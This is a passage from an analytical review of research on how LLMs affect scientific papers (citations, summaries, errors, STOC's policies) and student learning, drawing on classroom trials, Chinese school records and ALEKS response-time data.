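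An AI judge also decided which citations counted as unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that such judges disagree with one another, so rates from different studies are not comparable. A researcher could still measure a trend by running one judge on papers from before and after 2022. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the true rate rises from 20% to 25%, the share it flags rises from

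0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

to

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30%

Both levels are too high, but the measured rise of 4 points is close to the true 5. This comparison works only if the judge is equally accurate on old and new papers, and an LLM may be more accurate on older papers because they were in its training data. Neither *BibAgent* nor *OpenBioRQ* makes this comparison, so they do not show whether unsupported citations have become more common in published papers.

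### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also mislead when every fact in it comes from the right paper. If a drug helped most of the 60 patients in a trial, "the drug helped most patients in this trial" is accurate, but "the drug is effective" claims more than the trial showed. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

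Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so this fault may not disappear as models improve. But the newest models tested date from early 2025, which makes the percentages a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. The study also didn't measure what readers took from the summaries. Press officers and journalists exaggerate findings too, so the effect on public knowledge depends partly on whether chatbot summaries replace their work or the original papers.

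### More mistakes in AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared the number of mistakes within papers over time. They used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictory numbers, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The average number of mistakes flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 to 5.5 in about two years at TMLR.

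Most of the mistakes were minor, but some were serious. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. In another, a single error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. These two figures give a rough correction:

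actual mistakes ≈ flagged mistakes × precision / share found

By this formula, NeurIPS papers went from about 5.3 mistakes each to 8.2. The correction assumes the checker was equally accurate for every year, but the validation was too small to establish this. Longer appendices could also have raised the count, but it still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

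It is much less clear that LLMs caused the increase, because the study did not record which authors had used LLMs. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for the 2026 conference, so hurried authors and overworked reviewers could explain much of the increase. A better test would compare LLM-assisted papers with others from the same conference and year.

### Polished writing as a sign of quality

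Editors and reviewers have often taken good writing as a rough sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is, using preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

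More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

This is good evidence that polish had become a less reliable sign of quality, but the quality of the research may explain less of the reversal than it seems to. Reviewers may have marked down papers because they recognised and disliked LLM prose. Kusumegi and colleagues also say their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit an LLM's text, so the papers it identified may come disproportionately from careless authors.

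Their other main finding is more disputed. Authors appeared to post 36% to 60% more preprints after adopting LLMs, depending on the server. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption from the first month the detector flagged one of their abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this rule produces an apparent gain even if LLMs have no effect.

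Suppose a useless detector flags 5% of abstracts at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 5% chance of a flag, while one who posts four has a 19% chance. Authors therefore tend to post fewer papers than average in the months before their first flag, and output seems to rise afterwards. Renault and colleagues found the same pattern when they used random flags, neutral keywords or data from before ChatGPT.

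Kusumegi's team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), using four other designs that avoid the problem. The association remained positive in all four, and the team found no effect when they applied the same methods to data from before ChatGPT. A real association is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain and researchers who adopted LLMs may have been becoming more productive anyway. The dispute does not affect the finding about polished writing, which does not depend on when a researcher adopted an LLM.

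### Has research become narrower?

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that LLMs widen the range of work researchers read and cite, the opposite of what could happen if LLMs mostly recommended famous papers. They compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after Microsoft added an LLM to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26% higher rate and chose somewhat newer and less-cited papers. In a separate analysis, authors who adopted LLMs were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer on average.

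These changes are modest and come from an early period, and the Bing comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends. The comparison is still direct evidence against a simple prediction of narrowing.

More worryingly, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured how much of that space random batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers.

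Hao and colleagues also looked at papers that cite the same earlier work. These papers cited one another 22% less often if the earlier work had used AI, which suggests that researchers were gathering around popular results without building much on each other's work. Research probably became concentrated because AI methods need data, so scientists apply them mostly to topics where data are plentiful.

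This is weak evidence about chatbots, though. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, and most of the AI in them is older machine learning, such as programs that classify images. The analysis of LLMs is preliminary. The 4.63% is also a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline in the range of science over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to a field doesn't make the field narrower unless they replace more varied work.

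The two studies can both be right, because Hao and colleagues studied AI as a research method and Kusumegi and colleagues studied it mainly as an aid to writing and searching. A scientist could use a chatbot to find obscure books and still choose a topic because a large dataset is available for it.

### Errors that AI removes

A fair measure of damage also has to count the mistakes that AI finds or prevents. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built costs less than $0.50 a paper, so an author could run it before every submission. It suggested corrections for 207 of the confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections were right. STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, offered authors automated feedback on their papers before the submission deadline. AI agents have also found mistakes in reference databases and in decades-old papers, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking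 the scientific literature* (2026).

An error count for new papers already includes some of the benefit of using LLMs to find mistakes. If LLMs add two mistakes to a draft and help the author remove three, the published version has one fewer. Old papers need a separate count, because finding a mistake in one does not correct it. Correction can be slow, as when a journal left a fake reference in place for a year after publication.

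The clearest gains in accuracy are in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and many of these theorems now have proofs that a computer can check. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but once they have, the result is more trustworthy than an ordinary proof read by a few busy referees.

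### Correct papers that their authors don't understand

A correct proof can add little to human understanding if nobody has worked through it. The organisers of STOC changed their rules for 2027 in response to this problem. They write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They expected that some authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results because AI had displaced the effort of working them out.

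Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but must disclose any substantial use. The most unusual rule requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require an author to give the talk, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

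*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, supports the video as a check on understanding but raises the concern that reviewers will judge authors by their English. If they do, the rule could penalise some of the people whom LLMs help most with their writing.

The rules did not prevent a surge in submissions. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Mathematics papers on arXiv have increased similarly. Contaldi (2026) counted 8,203 new ones in September 2026, compared with 3,945 a year earlier, excluding those also listed under computer science. About two-thirds of the growth came from a larger number of authors, not from a few people posting many papers each. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049.

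Contaldi's counts don't show whether the extra papers are good or whether their authors understand them. He also suggests that senior researchers may now use AI for work they would once have shared with students, in which case fewer people would learn to do research. Submission records can't confirm this because they don't include career stage.

STOC's videos could provide more direct evidence. The organisers describe the new rules as experiments, and they could publish how many papers reviewers rejected because their authors could not explain them. Judging whether that number was unusual would be harder, because earlier rounds did not require such videos.

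## What do classroom experiments show about learning with chatbots?

A student who hands in correct homework may have learned the method or copied the answer from a chatbot. Education researchers therefore distinguish between performance (how well students do a task with help) and learning (what they can do later without it). A chatbot can improve performance while reducing learning, so the most useful classroom experiments also test students without the chatbot.

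### An open chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

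Only the help available during practice differed between classes. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades:

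| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The guardrails therefore prevented the loss, but students who used GPT Tutor learned no more than those with a textbook.

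Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Surveys that ask students whether chatbots help them learn are therefore weak evidence of whether they do.

How students used the chatbots may explain this. In the chat logs, most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help with it. Another possible explanation is that some students learned wrong methods from GPT Base, which gave the right answer only 51% of the time. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani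 and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch, a form of displaced effort, and that its errors had not misled them much.

Ready-made answers probably explain the harm, but the regression results in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, leave some room for doubt. They imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points on problems that GPT Base never got wrong, and a further loss of about 2 points at its average error rates. The margins of error are wide enough that either part could be zero. The GPT Tutor results can't separate the two causes, because its guardrails removed both the ready-made answers and most of the errors. A third chatbot that gave full solutions and was always right would have separated them. It would also have been closer to what students use now, since current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did.

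Dolan (2026) lists other limits in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The trial covered one subject in one school while chatbots were still a novelty, and measured only short-term outcomes. Each exam came straight after practice, so the 17% does not estimate how much students had lost by the end of the year.

### Explaining or writing

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain from an ordinary chatbot without guardrails. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A random draw decided who could use AI. All the students then took a short test without it. A week later, 205 returned for an unannounced second test and essay, both without AI.

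Among the 210 students in the first analysis, those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. But more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD when those who admitted it are excluded. On the second test, a week later, nobody broke the rules. The gain was then 3.9 points (0.21 SD), which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

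About 70% of the students allowed AI used it, mostly to have concepts explained. A research assistant read their conversations and sorted the users into three main types. "Augmentation" users worked with ChatGPT, "automation" users had it do the work, and mixed users did both. The table gives each type's difference from the group without AI, in SD:

| Type of use | Share of users | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
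| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Automation users handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later, without AI, they had lost that advantage. We would expect this if ChatGPT had replaced their own effort. But only 9% of users, six or seven people, were in this group, and they chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT. They also spent 15% less time studying than augmentation users, and may have cared less about the topic to begin with. The categories aren't very stable either, since Contractor and Reyes had classed 32% of users as automation users in the July version of the paper.

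Experiments are more convincing when they randomly choose which students to steer towards a particular type of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. In four, students scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests when the researchers had steered them towards working with the AI. In the other two, they did not score higher. In one of these, written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores.

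The Middlebury students who were allowed to use AI judged its effect more accurately than the Turkish students did. On average, they thought it had added 3.0 points to their second test score, close to the estimated 3.9. Students who were not allowed to use it thought it would have added 25.5 points.

### Trials that last for weeks

A week is still a short time to remember something. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed 89 students on a statistics course for seven weeks. All of them began by attempting questions with an AI tutor that withheld the answers, and then received the normal teaching. Akgun and Toker then assigned them at random to three kinds of practice:

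- The tutor asked questions from memory and adapted them to the student's earlier answers. This group averaged 78% on the final test.
- The tutor asked a fixed series of questions and gave no feedback. This group averaged 75%.
- Students asked the tutor whatever they liked. This group averaged 67%.

The difference between the first and last groups was large (0.92 SD) and statistically significant, while the other differences between groups were not. The good result for fixed questions suggests that much of the benefit came from recalling the material, which a printed quiz could also make students do. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether any of them learned more or less than they would have without it.

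Akgun and Toker excluded students who had incomplete data or did not follow the procedures, leaving 27, 28 and 34 students in the three groups. If the more demanding practice drove away weaker students, those who remained would have a higher average score. Students' scores on the first test did not predict their later results, even though the final test was a parallel version of it. The 14-question test may have been too imprecise to measure their understanding well.

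A semester-long comparison at the University of Massachusetts found no difference in exam scores. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes how the economist Christian Rojas taught the same course to two classes. He encouraged the 29 students in one class to use AI and gave them guidance on using it, and he barred the 28 students in the other from using it. Both classes took their exams on paper. Students in the AI class reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation, and were more satisfied with the course.

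If those reports are accurate, the AI class benefited by reaching the same standard with less work. But by the formula for trial size given earlier, a trial with groups this small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 SD or larger, so it could easily miss a loss as large as the one in Turkey. Rojas also compared only two classes, taught at different times of day, so any other difference between them could have hidden an effect.

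The results of longer trials depend on pupils continuing to make an effort. In a two-year randomised trial, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) added Khanmigo, an AI tutor, to daily remedial mathematics lessons at 18 middle schools. Only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, according to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026). Withholding answers can't make pupils think if they type very little to the tutor.

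### Why the results differ

The Turkish students were learning to solve problems, which takes practice. A chatbot that solved the problems for them replaced the activity the exam tested. The Middlebury students were learning about a new subject, and ChatGPT's explanations gave them another way to read about it. ChatGPT mainly replaced some of their writing, and they moved about 5% of their study time from writing to reading and searching. A test of writing skill might have shown a loss instead of the gain seen on the knowledge test, although the second essays at Middlebury showed no sign of a loss.

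Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same amount of time, and few students finished early. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result does not imply that widespread use will raise learning. The result shows that students can learn more per hour with a chatbot, but total learning also depends on how many hours they study. The University of Massachusetts students saved time, but nobody measured whether they learned anything else in that time.

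Results also depend on what the comparison group does. Contractor and Reyes point out that Kestin and colleagues (2025), whose college physics study is often cited as evidence that AI tutors help, compared AI with an active-learning class. That is a more demanding comparison than a passive lecture, but it doesn't show what students would have learned from the same AI outside such a course. Kestin and colleagues also let students choose how long to spend, so the result combines the effects of the tutor and study time.

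*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial that compared LearnLM, an AI model for teaching that worked under human supervision, with pre-written hints and human tutors. Pupils who had just made a mistake in mathematics got help and then a second try. With a pre-written hint, 65.4% solved the problem, compared with 91.2% after chatting with a human tutor. LearnLM was as effective as the human tutors. This is good evidence that an AI tutor can help pupils past a mistake, but success moments later is little evidence of what they will remember.

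### The danger of pooling

One widely shared review averaged the results of such studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning. Springer Nature retracted it in 2026, nearly a year after publication, because of discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis. The review had pooled 51 studies, according to Landymore's *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*. Ben Williamson, an Edinburgh researcher, objected that so many good studies could not have been completed in the time since ChatGPT's release. He added that some were of very poor quality and others too different to compare.

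Pooling many studies can give a precise but biased average. It can also combine outcomes that should be reported separately. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 0.48 SD and lowered exam scores by about 0.19 SD. A reviewer who averaged the two would report a benefit of 0.14 SD, even though students learned less with the tool.

Reviewers often look for such problems by comparing subgroups of studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another review, found no significant difference by study length or by how learning was measured. But a subgroup may contain few studies, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

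Contractor and Reyes pooled only experiments in which students took the tests without AI. Across 14 studies other than their own, the average gain was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is much better evidence of a benefit than the retracted review, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary chatbots, because many experiments in this field use specially designed tutors.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence that ChatGPT helps learning, but doesn't show that it harms learning. The better trials have to be judged on their own results.

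### Do learners notice a chatbot's errors?

Most of these trials can detect whether students learn less when a chatbot does the work for them, but not whether they pick up its errors. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the student learned nothing or learned something false. To measure whether students pick up errors, researchers have to know which false statements the chatbot made and look for them in students' answers. The most reliable way to do this is to plant the false statements deliberately.

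Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, programmed an introductory statistics chatbot to make a specific factual error on each of several topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. They could also report a problem using a button under each answer, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

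*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from Stevens Institute of Technology, found that participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the lower accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 points would be hard to explain without the errors.

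Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That works for experts, but beginners have few beliefs that a wrong answer would contradict. Accuracy fell more among participants who knew less about statistics, and those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two remedies. Shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, but this had mixed effects on learning and did not indicate which answers to doubt.

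Younger learners did better in *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, an experiment in which most of the 77 primary pupils could tell a robot's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The two findings are compatible if the pupils already knew enough arithmetic to judge the answers, while the statistics learners were relying on the chatbot to teach them something new.

Users may also say nothing about errors that nobody planted. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), experts judged 97.6% of the answers from an AI assistant for video lectures to be factually correct. In their messages, users never pointed out any of the errors, probably because most of the material was new to them. Human tutors also make mistakes. Computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reported five instances of certain kinds of mistake with a tutor they perceived as human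 and five with one they perceived as an AI. In both cases, they usually explained such mistakes away.

Researchers also have to plant errors in a way that allows a fair comparison. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils wrote the instructions for their own chatbots, and a hidden program made the replies false if it rated those instructions poorly. The pupils who wrote the weakest instructions therefore saw the most errors, so comparing them with the others would not isolate the effect of the errors. The design may still suit a lesson on why instructions matter.

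There is very little evidence on how long learners retain a chatbot's errors. The statistics experiment measured accuracy on practice problems while participants had the chatbot in front of them. The Turkish exam came only minutes after practice, and its results on errors were too imprecise to be conclusive. A better experiment would plant errors in the chatbot's answers and use the delayed quiz proposed earlier to count how many learners still gave the planted answer after a month. It would need a comparison group that read the same errors in a textbook. Researchers would also have to leave people with false beliefs for that month, since correcting them after the first session would spoil the measurement. They could reduce the risk by choosing errors that nobody is likely to act on and correcting them after the delayed quiz.

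## What do years of school records and test scores show?

Most classroom experiments end within weeks, and the researchers usually decide which chatbot the students can use. Schools and testing companies have years of marks from students who used whatever AI they liked, or none. These records can show whether losses build up over time. But nobody assigned the students to use AI, so researchers have to rule out other reasons for any change in marks.

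### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports the largest estimate of harm. It covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, about 90% of the county's secondary students. In late June 2025 the local education authority asked the students whether and when they had started using generative AI. About 80% had started, mostly with Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The authority also supplied up to 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams, and marks for weekly homework. Students collected and submitted the homework on a digital platform, which recorded how long they took.

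Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare changes in marks between students who started using AI and students who never did. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which avoids comparing students who start using AI with those who started earlier. The changes in marks below are percentages of the average mark among students not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Full effect of starting to use AI | Time to reach it |
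| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework marks | +18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −30% (from 64 to 45 minutes) | About 6 months |
| Monthly exam marks | −20% | About 6 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | About 2 years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | About 2 years |

Entrance exams cover several years of work, including material that students learned before they had AI, so it makes sense that scores on them fell more slowly. If the estimates are right, a trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of the loss. But the 24% and 18% apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years, and few had started by mid-2023. The average loss among all AI users who took the entrance exams in June 2025 was about 7%. These estimates are also less certain than those for the monthly exams, because the team had only one or two entrance exam results per student and could not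 check how scores were changing before students started using AI.

The losses seem to come mainly from students who had AI do their homework. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their assignments in less than 50 minutes, faster than the fastest non-users. These fast finishers got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. Strömberg and colleagues call this pattern "homework outsourcing", although they did not observe what the students typed into their chatbots. They count the 81% as outsourcing at least part of their homework, and the half of longer-term users who finished in under 45 minutes as outsourcing all of it.

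AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks, and their marks before AI had been about average. This is consistent with AI lowering marks by replacing students' own effort, since those who still did the work seem to have lost little. But students chose how long to spend, so making the others spend longer might not restore their marks. The time saved, 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week or 5% to 6% of total study time, also looks too small to explain the whole loss. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students who outsourced it probably outsourced other schoolwork too.

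Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5% in the monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. Losses averaged 27% in social science subjects, 22% in mathematics and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most experiments have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where the harm is greatest. The strongest third of students lost 24%, and the weakest third lost 16%.

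### Recalled dates and students who never started

All of these estimates depend on when students said they had started. Some had to recall a month almost three years earlier. Teachers told students to look up the registration dates in their apps, but Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether they did.

In the ten months before the reported month of adoption, the average exam marks of future users and never-users differed by only about 0.2% and followed almost the same trend. If many students had given a date that was too late, users' marks would have started falling during those months. Dates that were too early would make the effect appear to build up more slowly, which could explain part of the six-month delay.

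The flat trend doesn't rule out a bias in memory, though. A student whose marks fell in the autumn might assume that their AI use began then too. If many students did this, the data would show steady marks before the reported date and a drop after it, whatever caused the drop. Registration records from the chatbot companies would provide much more reliable dates.

The comparison group is another possible weakness. The researchers defined it in hindsight as the students who had never used AI by June 2025, only about a fifth of the total. A student whose marks collapsed for another reason in 2024 and who then turned to AI for help would count as a user, so the never-users might be students who had fewer problems. However, the two groups had similar family backgrounds and earlier marks, and the estimated loss stayed at 20% when the comparison group also included students who had not yet started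 using AI. That check is less useful for recent adopters, because the number of students yet to start shrank quickly from September 2024.

Some students who reported never using AI may also have hidden their use from a survey that their teachers sent them. If so, the true loss would be larger than the estimate.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises a more specific objection about parents who move away for work, as many do in parts of China. Their children's marks often fall, and if some of those children then started using AI, the fall would be wrongly attributed to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in their data lost more than 20% in six months without using AI. Most students were still non-users in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises often caused losses that large, such losses should have appeared among non-users in those years. The World Bank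 article accepts that such events could not explain the whole result, but says the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the study's estimate.

Teachers could also have distorted the results by setting easier exams as their students fell behind. But on exams that were the same in every school in the county, the loss was 23%, slightly larger than on the teachers' own exams. Students who did not use AI did not score significantly lower in classes with more AI users, so the team found no sign that AI had harmed them.

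### Is a loss of 1.4 standard deviations plausible?

The 20% fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD. If marks follow a bell curve, a loss that large would move an average student down to about the eighth percentile. The World Bank article calls the fall extraordinarily large by the standards of education research, and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The fall is also far larger than the loss of about 0.2 SD in the Turkish classroom trial. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates, which found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD.

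Strömberg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to averaging marks across subjects. A student who is weak in history may be strong in physics, so students differ less in their average across seven to nine subjects than in any one subject. The same loss therefore equals more SDs when the outcome is an average. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. The explanation is sound, but the loss in mathematics is still about four times as large as the single-subject loss in Turkey.

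They also point out that 20% is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial. That comparison is less convincing, because a percentage loss depends on how hard the exam was. The Turkish students without AI averaged 32 out of 100, so a 17% loss was about 5 points. On an easier exam with an average of 80, it would be about 14 points.

The size of the loss in SDs also depends on which SD is used. The 1.4 figure uses the SD of all marks in the data, including those of AI users, whose marks varied more after they started using AI. Among students with marks from September 2022, when hardly anyone used AI, the SD was about 10 or 11 points on the same scale, which would make a 20-point loss nearly 2 SD.

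There is reason to expect a larger effect than in the trials, because the Turkish students used a chatbot in four sessions of one subject, while the Chinese students could use AI for every subject, every week, for months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the county could overlook such a large loss because each teacher saw only one subject, where a fall of that size is not so rare. Non-users had a fall that large in about 4% of the monthly records. Students and parents saw all the marks, but they may not have connected a gradual fall with AI, especially when homework marks were rising. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size needs confirmation from another place, preferably with records of when students started using AI.

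The loss also seems to have shrunk over time. Students who had used AI for exactly five months had lost about 25% in early 2023, but only about 16% by June 2025. If better chatbots simply led students to outsource more, the loss should have grown. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have adapted. The loss shrank similarly when they followed only the students who started in October 2022, so a change in the kind of student using AI is unlikely to explain it. But some of those students' improvement may have come from practice with AI rather than from any change at school.

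Total damage still increased because so many more students started using AI. The team estimates that AI lowered the county's average exam mark by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% in June 2025.

### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, so it did not need to ask students about AI or rely on dates they recalled. Some ALEKS problems are word problems in plain text, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Others are graph problems, which require the student to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. These were much harder to hand to a chatbot during most of that period. If students were using AI to avoid the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time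 they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

The model assumes that the gap in the logarithm of study time changes by a fixed amount, *β*, each quarter. For college students *β* was −0.0284, so after eleven quarters the change was:

e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1 ≈ −27%

The unrounded figure is 26.9%. The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, because younger children usually have less unsupervised access to it. Time spent on graph problems stayed stable.

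The 26.9% is the estimated difference at the end of the eleven quarters, not the average over them. A model with one sudden drop instead of a steady decline gives an estimate of 10%, though it fits the data less well. The trends were also not quite parallel before ChatGPT, because college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems. Adjusting for that raises the estimated fall to 35.8%, but the adjustment assumes the earlier drift would have continued.

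Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 12.2 million response times from a version of ALEKS that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. On unsupervised tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, they did not change, with a margin of error of about 3% either way. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings, so this is good evidence that they were using AI on the unsupervised tests.

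The evidence that they learned less is weaker. ALEKS normally chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers, but it picks about one question in 30 at random. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed students' answers to these random questions on the test they take after a period of practice. The data included 6,698 answers, given under supervision, to 66 different questions. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over eleven quarters (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98).

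Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, their odds were 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 0.75 gives odds of 1.125, or about 53% right. The ends of the confidence interval would give about 46% and just under 60%, so the true loss could be large or almost zero.

As another check, the team shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels at random 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the real one appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, and in 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. The result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a few hundred more answers could move it to either side.

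On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why results rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The rise is almost certainly due to students using AI during the test. But the fall could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. Two findings count against that explanation: supervised students did not take longer over word problems, and their results showed no significant decline before ChatGPT. With so few answers, though, a slow earlier decline would be hard to detect.

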